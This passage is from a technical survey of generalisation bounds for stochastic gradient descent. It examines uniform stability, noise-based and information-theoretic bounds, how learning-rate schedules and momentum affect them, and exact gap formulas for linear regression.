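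A one-parameter example shows that the tighter upper bound does not hold in general. Let the loss on every shared example be −w²/2 for |w| up to ½, continuing as a straight line on either side. The example that differs between the two datasets has the same loss plus a linear term, −w/2 in one dataset and +w/2 in the other. All these losses satisfy L = 1 and β = 1. Let the learning rate be 1/t, so that a = 1.

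Both runs start at the top of the hill, where the shared examples have zero gradient, and stay there until they first use the differing example. If that happens at step t, one run moves to 1/(2t) and the other to −1/(2t). The remaining steps multiply the distance between them by about T/t, until the runs reach the straight slopes. So if the differing example comes up within the first √T steps, the runs end at least 1 apart, and their losses on a tilted test example differ by at least ½.

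The probability of such an early start is about √T/n, or 0.045 in the worked case. These runs contribute 0.022 to ε, and runs that separate later contribute nearly as much, so the total is at least 0.04. This exceeds the published bound, which is 0.032 even with its factor of 16. More importantly, the total is of order √T/n, as in the older bound, and not T/n². The same calculation for other values of a gives T^(a/(1+a))/n.

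The preprint's proof for shuffled data is wrong for pairs of runs that first use the differing example at step t. Immediately after that step, their parameters may be 2ηₜL apart. The proof instead uses an average distance that includes pairs that have not yet used the example, which is too small by a factor of about n/t. The burn-in bound of Hardt and colleagues is therefore the one to rely on, and its dependence on T and n is the best possible for this worst case.

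### Constant learning rates

For constant learning rates, Zhang and colleagues proved that uniform stability can deteriorate exponentially. There is a smooth non-convex loss and a pair of twin datasets for which, after more than n steps,

ε ≥ exp(aT/2)/n²

Here a is roughly ηβ. With a = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the right-hand side is about 10⁹⁹ after one epoch.

The function behind this result is a quadratic, ½wᵀAw − y x·w, where x is the input, y its label and A a fixed matrix. It resembles the paper's convex example, except that the flat direction now curves downwards, with curvature −β. As before, only the differing example pushes the runs along this direction. With probability 1/n, SGD uses that example at the first step and sends the runs in opposite directions. The curvature then multiplies the distance between them by 1 + ηβ at every later step, whichever example SGD uses. One factor of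 1/n in the bound is the probability of this early separation, and the other comes from slack in the proof.

The quadratic has no lower bound, so the losses of both runs go to minus infinity. Cross-entropy loss can't, because it is never negative. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, ε can't exceed either 1 or T/n, so exponential growth must stop early.

A constant learning rate still gives poor uniform stability when the loss is bounded. On the rounded hill, at a rate of 0.01, the two runs are 0.01 apart after first using the differing example, and this distance grows to 1 in about 460 more steps. Nearly every pair of runs that has used the example has therefore separated fully. After one epoch of sampling with replacement, 63% of pairs have used it, and ε is at least 0.3. Flattening the slopes further out would keep the loss bounded without changing this figure much. So at a constant rate,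 no proof can improve the simple bound T/n by more than a constant factor without further assumptions about the loss or the data.

Lowering the rate tenfold on this hill would slow the separation, but not prevent it. The runs would start 0.001 apart and reach a distance of 1 after about 6,900 steps, which is only 14% of an epoch. A lower constant rate therefore makes little difference to stability over a long run.

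### Unstable algorithms can have small gaps

None of these lower bounds applies to the generalisation gap of a real network, because they concern uniform stability, which is a worst-case measure, while the expected gap is an average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this worst-case condition makes generalisation easy to prove but can be too strong for large non-convex models.

SGD can have poor uniform stability and still have a small expected generalisation gap. For example, a training loss may have two valleys, and swapping one training example may decide which valley a run ends in. If the two solutions give very different losses on a particular test image, uniform stability is poor. But if the bottoms of the valleys are two fixed parameter vectors, the same for every training set, SGD has little opportunity to overfit by choosing between them. For a loss between 0 and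 1, a standard inequality limits the expected gap to √(ln 2/(2n)), however the choice depends on the data. With n = 50,000 training examples, this limit is about 0.003.

In practice the valleys move a little with the training set. *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (2022) treats such a case, with a loss made up of smooth, strongly convex pieces. After enough steps, the bound from uniform stability is at least a constant however large n is, while a different bound on the same gap goes to zero as n grows and does not rise with more steps. Shin and Park found that for convex losses, too, the generalisation error of a version of gradient descent with rounded parameters can be clearly smaller than its uniform stability.

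Parameter distance can also overstate how much two networks differ. Two runs may end with distant parameters only because their hidden units are in a different order. The product of L and the distance would then be large, even though the difference in loss would be zero.

### The theorems and practical schedules

The theorem of Hardt and colleagues requires a learning rate that never rises and never exceeds c/t. Any decreasing schedule meets this condition if c is set to the largest value of tηₜ. In the 2015 schedule of He and colleagues, the rate stays at 0.1 until step 32,000, so c is 3,200. With β = 1, the exponent of T is then 0.9997, and the bound is almost the same as T/n, which is 1.28 at the end of training. Their batches of 128 loosen the bound further, because each step is 128 times as likely to include the example that differs between the two training sets.

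The two later cuts don't affect c, because the step just before the first cut sets it, and tηₜ never rises above 480 after that cut. To keep c at 1 with a starting rate of 0.1, the first cut would have to come right after step 10.

Each cut in the learning rate slows the growth of the exponential bound, because a lower rate adds less to the cumulative total, but the bound is still too large to be useful. The convex section's staircase schedule runs at 0.01 for 50 epochs, at 0.001 for 25 and at 0.0001 for the last 25. The final stage alone adds 125 to the cumulative rate, so with β = 1 the proof allows the distance between two runs to grow by a factor of e¹²⁵, or about 10⁵⁴, during that stage.

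#### The smoothness constant

The examples so far used β = 1, but real networks may have a much larger β. *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) cites curvature measurements to argue that β exceeds 1 in many situations. With a learning rate of 1/t, the burn-in bound after one epoch is about n^(−1/(1+β)). For n = 50,000, this is 0.004 at β = 1, 0.37 at β = 10 and 0.90 at β = 100. At β = 10, reducing the bound tenfold would take 10¹¹ times as much data.

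Many networks have no finite smoothness constant β. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss has a kink wherever a unit switches on. Ma and colleagues replace smoothness with "approximate smoothness", which lets the gradient differ by a limited amount from that of a smooth function.

Rescaling the weights causes another difficulty. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. But the second layer now receives inputs ten times as large, so the curvature of the loss with respect to its weights is 100 times as high. Larger factors can therefore make β arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes.

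#### Slow training at a 1/t rate

A small βc keeps the burn-in bound low but may prevent the network from learning. In a direction where the loss is quadratic with curvature λ, a step at rate c/t multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − λc/t, so after T steps about T^(−λc) of the original distance remains. With βc = 1, about 85% of the distance remains after 5 million steps in a direction with a hundredth of the maximum curvature. Raising βc to 10 would reduce this to about 20% but raise the bound from 0.045 to 25.

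When Ma and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the network learned faster and reached a higher test accuracy with a learning rate proportional to 1/√t than with one proportional to 1/t. They also compared the schedules on a three-layer ReLU network, choosing the best starting rate for each from a grid between 0.00001 and 10. The 1/t schedule still gave a lower training accuracy, so a badly chosen starting rate probably does not explain the difference.

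Their theory is consistent with the experiments. For a class of networks whose output grows as the cube of the scale of the weights, they show that, under further conditions that ensure convergence, the excess training loss falls at least as fast as a power of 1/T when learning rates are of order 1/√t or higher. For some 1/t schedules, they can guarantee only a power of 1/log T, which falls much more slowly because log T is only about 15 at T = 5 million. Both results are upper bounds on the training loss, so they don't prove that training with a 1/t schedule must be slow, but the experiments suggest that it often is.

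Hardt and colleagues prove that SGD generalises well if it reaches a low training loss quickly, but they leave open whether it will.

#### Random labels

Uniform stability has to hold for random labels as well as true ones. With random labels and ten equally likely classes, no network can have an expected test error below 90%, so one that fits its training labels perfectly has a gap of 90 percentage points. Large image classifiers can fit random labels perfectly with ordinary schedules. The expected gap cannot exceed ε, so under those schedules ε must be about 0.9 or more for a loss between 0 and 1 that closely follows the classification error.

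This holds regardless of how the bound is proved. It also means that when ε is 0.045, as it can be for a slow enough 1/t schedule, SGD can't have memorised random labels, because its training loss would be within 0.045 of its test loss on average. For schedules that do allow memorisation, uniform stability can't give a useful bound because it doesn't take account of the data.

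## Bounds that use the data, the noise or the network's form

Proofs that improve on these worst-case bounds need an extra assumption. Some average over datasets, some add noise to SGD or to its analysis, and one uses how a network's output scales with its weights. Several allow learning rates that fall more slowly than 1/t.

### Averaging over datasets

The step from stability to the gap only needs an average over training sets drawn from the source of the data. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, define on-average stability in this way. For convex losses they follow two runs on twin datasets, as Hardt and colleagues did, but keep the actual length of each gradient where the older proof used its upper limit L:

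expected gap ≤ (2L/n) Σ ηₜ E‖∇f(wₜ; zₜ)‖

Here zₜ is the example used at step t. A step with a small gradient adds little to this bound, whatever the learning rate. If the test loss at the starting point w₁ is close to the best possible, the gradients are small on average, apart from the noise from differences between examples.

For non-convex losses, the aim is to replace the smoothness constant β, which is a worst case over all parameters, with the curvature near w₁. A Taylor expansion around w₁ shows that a step on a shared example stretches the distance between two runs by a factor of at most

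1 + ηₜ(‖∇²f(w₁; z)‖ + ρr)

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, r is the average distance that the two runs have moved from w₁, and ρ limits how fast the curvature can change. With learning rates c/t, the runs don't move far, so r stays small. The rest of the proof is the burn-in argument, and it gives

ε ≤ ((1 + 1/(cγ))/n) · (2cL²)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (RT)^(cγ/(1+cγ))

This is the worst-case formula with γ in place of β and with R, the expected test loss of the trained network, included. Up to logarithmic factors, γ is the average curvature at w₁ plus a term that grows with c, and it is never larger than β. A lower c reduces the exponent directly, and it also reduces γ because the runs stay where the curvature at w₁ is still a good guide. Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest using loss and curvature to choose among several starting points, such as networks pre-trained on other tasks.

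The theorem covers only a single pass through the data, although Ma and colleagues list it as a result for several passes. It also requires c to be at most 1/(16β² log² T). With β = 1 and one pass through 50,000 examples, that means c ≤ 0.0005, so the learning rates over the whole pass add up to at most 0.006. If L = 1, the parameters can then move at most 0.006 from their starting point.

In 2017 Kuzborskij and Lampert evaluated the formula for a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST. Its value was about a tenth of the worst-case formula's, and lower still when SGD started from a partly trained network. They plotted the measured gap beside the two bounds but gave no ratio. The comparison also doesn't test the theorem, because they used c = 0.001 and estimated β at 1,692. For that β, the theorem requires c to be below 10⁻⁹, even for a run of 200 steps.

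A bound for the last step doesn't limit the largest gap during the run, since the step with the largest gap depends on the data. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, bound the largest gap by combining stability with a measure of the complexity of the parameters' path. Their result for non-convex SGD still requires learning rates of at most c/t, and it adds up the burn-in bounds of all steps. Ignoring constants, with βc = 0.5 and n = 50,000, the sum exceeds 1 after about 4,000 steps, which is less than a tenth of an epoch.

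### Adding noise to the updates

Two runs near a ridge between two valleys can end far apart because of one example. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, call this "fence-sitting". Random noise in the updates makes the choice of valley partly a matter of chance, so a single example changes only the odds. The algorithm they study, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds Gaussian noise to every step:

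wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ∇f(wₜ; zᵢ) + √(2τηₜ) ξₜ

Here ξₜ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and τ sets the noise level.

Their proof compares the probability distributions of the two runs' parameters, rather than the parameters themselves, using the squared Hellinger distance, ½∫(√p − √q)². This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Applying the same update to both runs cannot increase it, however far apart the update moves their parameters. The argument therefore doesn't depend on curvature, which removes the exponential growth from the bound.

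The differing example still separates the two distributions, but the noise hides part of its effect. In the simplest case, with full gradients and infinitely small steps, the squared Hellinger distance grows by at most L²/(8n²τ) per unit of cumulative learning rate. (L here limits the difference between the gradients of two examples.) For a loss between 0 and 1, this leads to

ε ≤ (L/(√2 n)) · √(Σηₜ/τ)

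For steps on single examples, Mou and colleagues obtain a bound of order

(1/n) · (k₀ + L√(Σηₜ/τ))

where k₀ is the number of steps before the learning rate falls below about τ/L², and the sum runs over the later steps. Decay has a clear role in this formula. The gradient part of an update is proportional to η and the noise to √η, so a lower rate hides the gradient better. Above the threshold, every step adds 1/n, as in the simple bound T/n. Below it, the bound grows only with the square root of the cumulative rate.

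With n = 50,000, L = 1, τ = 0.02 and a constant rate of 0.01, this bound is about 0.032 after 100 epochs, ignoring constant factors, compared with 2 for the convex bound without noise. Cutting the rate tenfold after epoch 50 and again after epoch 75 lowers the bound to 0.023. Over the last 50 epochs, the bound rises by 0.0006 with the cuts and by 0.009 without them.

But few networks could learn with so much noise. Around a quadratic minimum, noise at level τ adds τ/2 to the average loss for every curved direction. With a million such directions and τ = 0.02, the average loss is 10,000 above the minimum. Reducing this excess to 0.01 would require τ = 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the threshold for the learning rate would fall to the same value. All the practical schedules keep the learning rate far above that threshold, so the bound returns to T/n.

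Mou and colleagues also prove a bound for SGLD with a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². It compares the distribution of the trained parameters with a reference distribution chosen before training, a method known as PAC-Bayes. The bound is of order

√((1/(nτ)) Σ ηₜ exp(−(λ/2)(s_T − sₜ)) E‖gₜ‖²)

where gₜ is the gradient without the penalty and sₜ is the cumulative learning rate up to step t. It shrinks more slowly with n than the stability bound does, but it uses the gradients that SGD actually meets, so it can distinguish true labels from random ones. The exponential factor means that early steps gradually stop counting.

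Learning-rate decay therefore also has an opposing effect on the bound, because past steps lose their weight more slowly at a lower rate. At λ = 0.0005, the weight of a past step halves every 5.5 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, but only every 55 epochs at 0.001. If the gradients stay the same size, the bound levels off at a value that does not depend on the learning rate. If they shrink, more training at a high rate can lower the bound, because small late terms replace large early ones. Cutting the rate largely preserves the early terms.

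#### Bounds that stop growing

Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, prove that the gap itself has a ceiling when SGLD runs with weight decay at a constant rate. The loss must be Lipschitz and smooth, and batches must contain m < n examples. For a network with d parameters, they show that

|expected gap| ≤ C · min(ηT, (C₁ + 1)n/(n − m)) · (m/n + √(ηd))

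where C and C₁ don't depend on T or n.

The proof chooses the noise in the two runs so that it tends to bring them together. Along the line joining the runs, one receives the mirror image of the other's noise. Weight decay keeps the runs from drifting far away, and a suitable measure of the distance between them shrinks on average whenever the batch leaves out the differing example. A batch that includes the example pushes them apart by a limited amount. These two effects balance, much as they do for strongly convex losses. With full-batch gradients, every step includes the differing example, and this bound grows without limit.

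Unless weight decay is very strong, the bound's ceiling is too high to reach in practice. For λ < β, C₁ contains the factor exp(2L²(β − λ)/(τλ²)). With L = β = 1, τ = 0.02 and λ = 0.0005, this is about e^(400,000,000), and the bound grows linearly until the cumulative rate reaches that size. For λ ≥ β the constants are moderate, but then the penalised loss is convex. The learning rate η would also have to be tiny, 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, to make the term √(ηd) as small as 1/n for n = 50,000 and a million parameters.

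SGD is random even without added noise, and its noise can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, depending on the learning rate and batch size. Raj, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions*, model SGD as gradient descent plus heavy-tailed noise. Their stability bound does not grow with time if the loss pulls distant parameters back towards the centre. The bound holds for a Lipschitz substitute for the training loss, and it need not rise or fall steadily as the tails get heavier. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, analyse clipped and normalised SGD with heavy-tailed gradients. They bound the difference between the training and test gradients, but this does not bound the difference in loss.

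### Noise that exists only in the proof

Another group of bounds starts from information theory. The mutual information I(W; S) measures how much the trained parameters W reveal about the training set S. If the loss on a random example has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, then

|expected gap| ≤ √(2R² I(W; S)/n)

A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this with R = ½. For plain SGD the mutual information may be infinite, because the parameters can encode the training set exactly.

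In 2021 Neu and colleagues found a way around this without changing the algorithm, and Wang and Mao simplified their bound in 2022. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, summarise both results. SGD runs as usual. The proof follows a second, imaginary path that receives the same updates plus Gaussian noise with variance σₜ² per parameter. The noise limits how much information each update can reveal, and the proof adds up these contributions. It then pays for the difference in loss between the noisy and the real parameters. In a slightly simplified form, the bound of Wang and Mao is

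|expected gap| ≤ √((R²/n) Σ ηₜ²Vₜ/σₜ²) + h Σσₜ²

Vₜ is the variance of the batch gradient at step t, and h is the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all parameter directions at the end of training. The last term is an approximation for small noise. The bound works for any schedule fixed in advance and needs no smoothness constant. It also depends on the data, since Vₜ and h can differ between true and random labels.

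The squared learning rates suggest that decay is very effective, because a tenfold cut makes the first sum grow a hundred times more slowly. But this assumes the same imaginary noise at every step, and the proof is free to use less noise when the updates are smaller. The best choice is to make σₜ² proportional to ηₜ√Vₜ. The bound is then a little under twice

(hR²/n)^(1/3) · (Σ ηₜ√Vₜ)^(2/3)

This bound again depends on a plain sum of the learning rates, now weighted by the standard deviation of the gradients. If the learning rate and gradient variance are constant, the bound grows like T^(2/3). Cutting the rate tenfold after epoch 50 and again after epoch 75 of 100 lowers the bound's final value by 35%. The bound also grows more slowly when the gradient variance falls, so it may flatten once the network fits its training examples, even without learning-rate decay.

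The bound is still loose. With h = 10, R = ½ and n = 50,000, it stays below 1 only while the weighted sum is below about 54. With Vₜ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the sum reaches 54 after about 5,400 steps, or 11% of an epoch.

The best noise depends on Vₜ, which is unknown before training, but the 2021 and 2022 proofs require the noise to be fixed in advance. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the noise at step t depend on earlier parameters, batches and gradients, but not on the current batch or anything later. Each step is still Gaussian given the past, so the bound on the information it reveals still holds.

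The proof compares the noisy path with a reference path that doesn't depend on the training set, so the reference can't always reproduce noise that depends on the data. Any mismatch between the two noise distributions adds another term to the bound. This term disappears when the reference can reproduce the noise exactly, for instance when the noise follows a fixed or public rule. The extension makes the analysis more flexible but doesn't establish slower growth in T.

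#### A bound with fresh noise at every step

Xiong and colleagues try to stop the imaginary noise from accumulating. At each step, they add fresh noise to the real parameters and discard the noise of the step before. For a loss with absolute value at most B, they state that the gap is at most

(BG/n) · √(2Σηₜ²/σₜ²) + the change in loss caused by the latest noise

where G limits how much the gradients of different examples differ. If the total curvature h does not grow with n, a noise level of order n^(−1/3) gives a bound of order n^(−2/3).

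The theorem can't be right as stated. If the learning rate is already low, replacing every step with 100 steps at a hundredth of the rate barely changes the path of training, but it makes Σηₜ² 100 times smaller and the first term ten times smaller. In the limit of infinitely small steps that term vanishes, and since σ can be arbitrarily small, the bound on the gap would be zero.

A bounded version of the coin-flip loss is a counterexample. Let f(w; z) = z sin w, where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and start at w = 0. With very small steps, the expected gap at a cumulative learning rate of √n is about 0.61/√n, or 0.0027 for n = 50,000. The induction over steps is wrong because it starts each step from the previous step's noisy parameters. SGD continues from the noise-free ones, so the old noise no longer hides any difference between the runs. The 2021 and 2022 proofs avoid this problem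 because their noise accumulates.

Xiong and colleagues computed both kinds of bound for a three-layer network on MNIST and for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The bound with accumulating noise rose steadily with each epoch. The bound with fresh noise was lower, stayed level and followed the shape of the measured gap more closely. The researchers set the unknown constant R to 1, so neither curve is guaranteed to bound the gap for these networks. Still, the steady rise of the bound with accumulating noise suggests that it overstates how fast the gap grows.

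### Networks whose output scales with their weights

Ma and colleagues prove a stability bound for homogeneous networks trained with learning rates that fall like 1/√t. A network is homogeneous of degree H if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^H, as happens in a ReLU network with H layers and no bias terms. With two classes, the class such a network chooses depends only on the direction of its weight vector, not its length. Ma and colleagues therefore measure the gap in loss after rescaling the weights to length 1.

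Their key step converts the learning rate into an effective rate for the direction:

effective rate = ηₜ‖wₜ‖^(H−2)

For H = 3, the effective rate is ηₜ‖wₜ‖. The main theorem uses the loss max(0, −yŷ), where y = ±1 is the label and ŷ is the output. A misclassified example has a lower loss when the output is closer to zero, so a gradient step on it shrinks the weights. If enough examples remain misclassified, ‖wₜ‖ falls at least as fast as 1/√t. A learning rate of order 1/√t can then produce an effective rate of order 1/t, and the burn-in argument applies to the direction of the weights.

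The expected gap is at most a constant times

T^(q/(q+1))/n

with q = (4c₂/ℓ*)(ℓₘₐₓ + β/H). Here ℓ* is the lowest possible test loss and ℓₘₐₓ the highest loss on any example, both for weights of length 1, and c₂ ≥ 1 depends on the learning rates. The theorem shows that suitable schedules exist, but does not cover every schedule of order 1/√t. In an experiment with a three-layer ReLU network, the schedule 1/(t‖wₜ‖), which has an effective rate of 1/t by design, reached about the same training accuracy as 1/√t.

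The conditions exclude the usual way of training image classifiers, because the labels must be noisy, so that ℓ* is above zero, and the training loss must never fall below ℓ*/2. A network that memorises its noisy labels breaks the second condition, and once its training loss is below ℓ*/2, its gap is at least ℓ*/2. The shrinking weights are also specific to this setting. Under cross-entropy, the weights of a classifier that fits all its training examples grow.

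Since ℓₘₐₓ is at least ℓ*, q is always above 4, and the bound grows faster than T^0.8. If we ignore constants and take n = 50,000, it reaches 1 within 15 epochs. In an example that Ma and colleagues use to show that their conditions are compatible, q is at least 34, and the bound reaches 1 after about 1.4 epochs. Their result explains how training can be stable when the learning rate appears to decay more slowly than 1/t, but the direction of the weights still has to settle at a rate of 1/t.

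### Momentum

Momentum carries earlier gradients forward, so it can also carry forward the effect of the training example on which two datasets differ. Lei and colleagues describe a case, due to Attia and Koren, that uses Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of momentum that computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current parameters. For some convex losses, this method's uniform stability deteriorates at least exponentially with the number of steps, whereas that of plain gradient descent deteriorates only linearly when the loss is smooth.

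Lei and colleagues prove stability under different assumptions from Attia and Koren, who consider full gradients and the worst pair of datasets. Lei and colleagues use one random example per step and average over datasets drawn from the same source. Their main theorem also keeps the momentum μ constant and below 1, so the influence of an old gradient is multiplied by μ at every step. The classical version of Nesterov's method raises μ towards 1 as t/(t + 3), so the influence fades ever more slowly and the factor 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2) in their bound would grow without limit.

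A β-smooth loss that is never negative satisfies ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2βf, so its gradients are small wherever the loss is small. Their proof uses this inequality instead of a Lipschitz constant, and the resulting stability bound improves as training lowers the loss.

Lei and colleagues also mention an earlier lower bound for SGD with ordinary momentum on convex losses, whose authors proposed using momentum only early in training. Instability that grows without limit over many epochs would not contradict the 2026 proof, because the bound for plain SGD also grows without limit. With momentum, the expected gap for the coin-flip loss wz is about

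ηT/((1 − μ)n)

At μ = 0.9, this is ten times the value for plain SGD, entirely because momentum makes the updates larger. Lowering η tenfold to compensate gives the same gap as without momentum. Likewise, the higher effective learning rate accounts for a factor of 10 in the upper bound's 32, leaving a factor of only about 3 that could be due to momentum itself. The proof applies to smooth convex losses, so this effect could be larger in deep networks.

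### Permitted schedules and growth

The table leaves out constants and the dependence on n. It also omits the bound with fresh noise, because its proof fails.

| Bound | Main assumptions | Learning rates | Growth during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzborskij and Lampert, non-convex | Curvature changes slowly; one pass | c/t with a very small c | T^(cγ/(1+cγ)) |
| Mou and colleagues, stability | Added Gaussian noise; bounded loss | Any | T above the threshold rate, √(Σηₜ) below it |
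| Mou and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Added Gaussian noise; weight decay | Any | Levels off |
| Farghly and Rebeschini | Added Gaussian noise; weight decay; smooth, Lipschitz loss | Constant | ηT up to a very high ceiling |
| Wang and Mao | Loss without heavy tails; noise only in the proof | Any schedule fixed in advance | (Σηₜ√Vₜ)^(2/3) with the best noise |
| Ma and colleagues, H = 3 | Homogeneous network; noisy labels that it does not memorise | Some schedules of order 1/√t | T^(q/(q+1)) with q > 4 |
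| Lei and colleagues | Smooth convex loss; constant momentum | Constant | As for plain SGD |

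## Models in which the gap can be calculated exactly

For linear regression with noisy labels, an exact formula gives the expected generalisation gap under any learning-rate schedule. It gives the gap's actual growth, whereas the bounds in the earlier sections give only an upper limit. It also shows separately how much a lower learning rate slows the memorisation of noise and how much it slows learning of the signal.

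### A formula for linear regression

Suppose that the inputs x₁, …, xₙ are fixed and that each label is yₖ = f(xₖ) + εₖ, where the noise terms εₖ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The model predicts ŷₖ = w·xₖ, and its error is the average squared difference between labels and predictions. To measure the gap, draw a fresh label ỹₖ for each of the same inputs. It has the same distribution as yₖ but is independent of the trained model, so

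E[(ỹₖ − ŷₖ)²] − E[(yₖ − ŷₖ)²] = 2E[yₖŷₖ] − 2E[ỹₖŷₖ] = 2 Cov(yₖ, ŷₖ)

Averaging over the training set gives

expected gap = (2/n) Σₖ Cov(yₖ, ŷₖ)

The gap is therefore large when predictions vary with the noise in their own labels. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces this result to the statistician Bradley Efron, who called the gap "optimism" in 1986. The result holds for any model and any training method under squared error, including deep networks, but the covariance is easy to calculate only in simple cases.

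Gradient descent on half the average squared error, with the full training set at every step, changes the vector of predictions by

ŷₜ₊₁ = ŷₜ − ηₜK(ŷₜ − y)

where K is the n × n matrix with entries xⱼ·xₖ/n. Each eigenvector of K is a direction in which the predictions move independently of the others, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the training loss in that direction. A step multiplies the remaining error in direction i by 1 − ηₜλᵢ. If the weights start at zero, the model has after T steps fitted a fraction

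1 − ∏ₜ(1 − ηₜλᵢ)

of whatever the labels contain in that direction, signal and noise alike. The noise has variance σ² in every direction, so the covariances add up to σ² times the sum of these fractions:

expected gap = (2σ²/n) Σᵢ [1 − ∏ₜ(1 − ηₜλᵢ)]

This is a special case of a formula that Rosset and Tibshirani's *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives for all methods whose predictions are linear in the labels.

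The formula also holds for SGD if each step draws its batch at random from the whole training set. The average update is then the full-gradient update, and because updates are linear in the weights, the weights averaged over all random draws follow gradient descent exactly. The covariance between the predictions and the labels depends only on these average weights. SGD noise raises the training error and the error on fresh labels by the same amount, so it cancels out of the gap. With shuffled epochs the formula is only approximate, because the draws within an epoch are not independent.

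Early in training, each fraction is close to λᵢ Σηₜ, and the gap is about

(2σ²/n) · (Σλᵢ) · (Σηₜ)

The gap at first grows in proportion to the cumulative learning rate, as the worst-case bound for convex losses does. But each direction can contribute at most 2σ²/n, which it reaches when the model has fitted all the noise in that direction. With p directions, the gap levels off at 2σ²p/n, even at a constant learning rate.

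### Four schedules compared

Suppose there are n = 100 examples, with σ² = 1 and thirty directions, ten each with curvature 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The gap then can't exceed 0.6. To show how much each schedule worsens the fit, suppose also that the noise-free labels have a mean square of 3, spread equally over the thirty directions. The training and test errors are then both 4 before training. The table gives expected values for full-gradient training.

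| Schedule | Fitted at λ = 1 | Fitted at λ = 0.1 | Fitted at λ = 0.01 | Training error | Error on fresh labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1, step 500 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 1.10 | 1.58 | 0.48 |
| Constant 0.1, step 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.1, cut to 0.01 at step 500, step 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 1.07 | 1.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.1/t, step 1,000 | 53% | 7% | 0.7% | 2.97 | 3.09 | 0.12 |

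At the constant rate, the gap reaches 0.29 within 50 steps, more than half its value at step 1,000. Training has converged in the steep directions by then, and later growth comes from the flatter ones. Over the last 500 steps, the gap rises by 0.049 at the constant rate and by 0.006 after the cut, so the cut slows its growth by a factor of about eight. The 0.1/t schedule gives by far the smallest gap but also the worst model, because training has barely begun in twenty of the thirty directions.

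The cut run has the smaller gap but the higher error on fresh labels, 1.55 against 1.38. That ranking depends on where the signal is. If the ten flattest directions contained only noise, the gaps would be the same as before, but the errors on fresh labels would be 1.22 with the cut and 1.24 without it. In general, further fitting in a direction is worthwhile as long as the unfitted fraction exceeds

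σ²/(fᵢ² + σ²)

where fᵢ² is the squared size of the signal in that direction, summed over the examples. In the table's example fᵢ² is 10, and the flattest directions would reach this point after about 2,400 steps at a rate of 0.1.

As long as ηₜλᵢ is well below 1, the product in the formula is close to exp(−λᵢ Σηₜ). All schedules then move the average weights along the same path, and the cumulative learning rate determines how far the weights travel. The run whose learning rate was cut ends almost exactly where the constant-rate run is at step 550. In this model, a cut slows memorisation and learning by the same factor, and stopping the constant-rate run at step 550 would have given almost the same gap with 450 fewer steps.

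### The noise of SGD

Decay does have one advantage over stopping early, and it comes from the term that cancels out of the gap. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, calculate the expected test loss of SGD on a linear model exactly. When every step uses a fresh batch of m examples with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, the loss does not fall all the way to the noise level σ². It settles above it, and for low learning rates their formula reduces to an excess of about

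(η/m) · σ² Σλᵢ/2

which is proportional to the SGD temperature η/m. With the curvatures of the example and batches of ten, the excess is about 0.06 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.006 at a rate of 0.01. On a fixed training set, a cut removes noise of this kind from the training error and the error on fresh labels equally. Test error can therefore drop soon after a cut while the gap stays where it was.

A similar term appears in networks with a hidden layer. In *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) train a two-layer "student" network on the noisy outputs of a smaller "teacher" network. For low learning rates, the student's final error relative to the noise-free teacher is proportional to ησ² times the number of surplus hidden units. Label noise keeps the weights of these surplus units fluctuating around values at which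 the units would have no effect on the output. Each example is used only once, so this error doesn't come from memorising a training set.

### New inputs

A test set normally has new inputs as well as new labels. Rosset and Tibshirani split the resulting gap into three parts:

gap on new inputs = gap on fresh labels + excess bias + excess variance

Excess bias is how much larger the squared error of the average prediction is at new inputs than at the training inputs, and excess variance is the same difference for the variance of the predictions. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that neither can be negative for a fully trained least-squares fit. If the inputs are Gaussian and the true function is linear, a fully trained model with 30 weights and 100 examples has a gap of 0.6σ² at the training inputs and 0.73σ² at new ones.

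The excess variance can be negative before training has converged. Rosset and Tibshirani show this for ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights, when the penalty is heavy. The excess variance can also be negative in the first steps of gradient descent, because the noise in a label at first affects the prediction for its own input more than predictions for other inputs.

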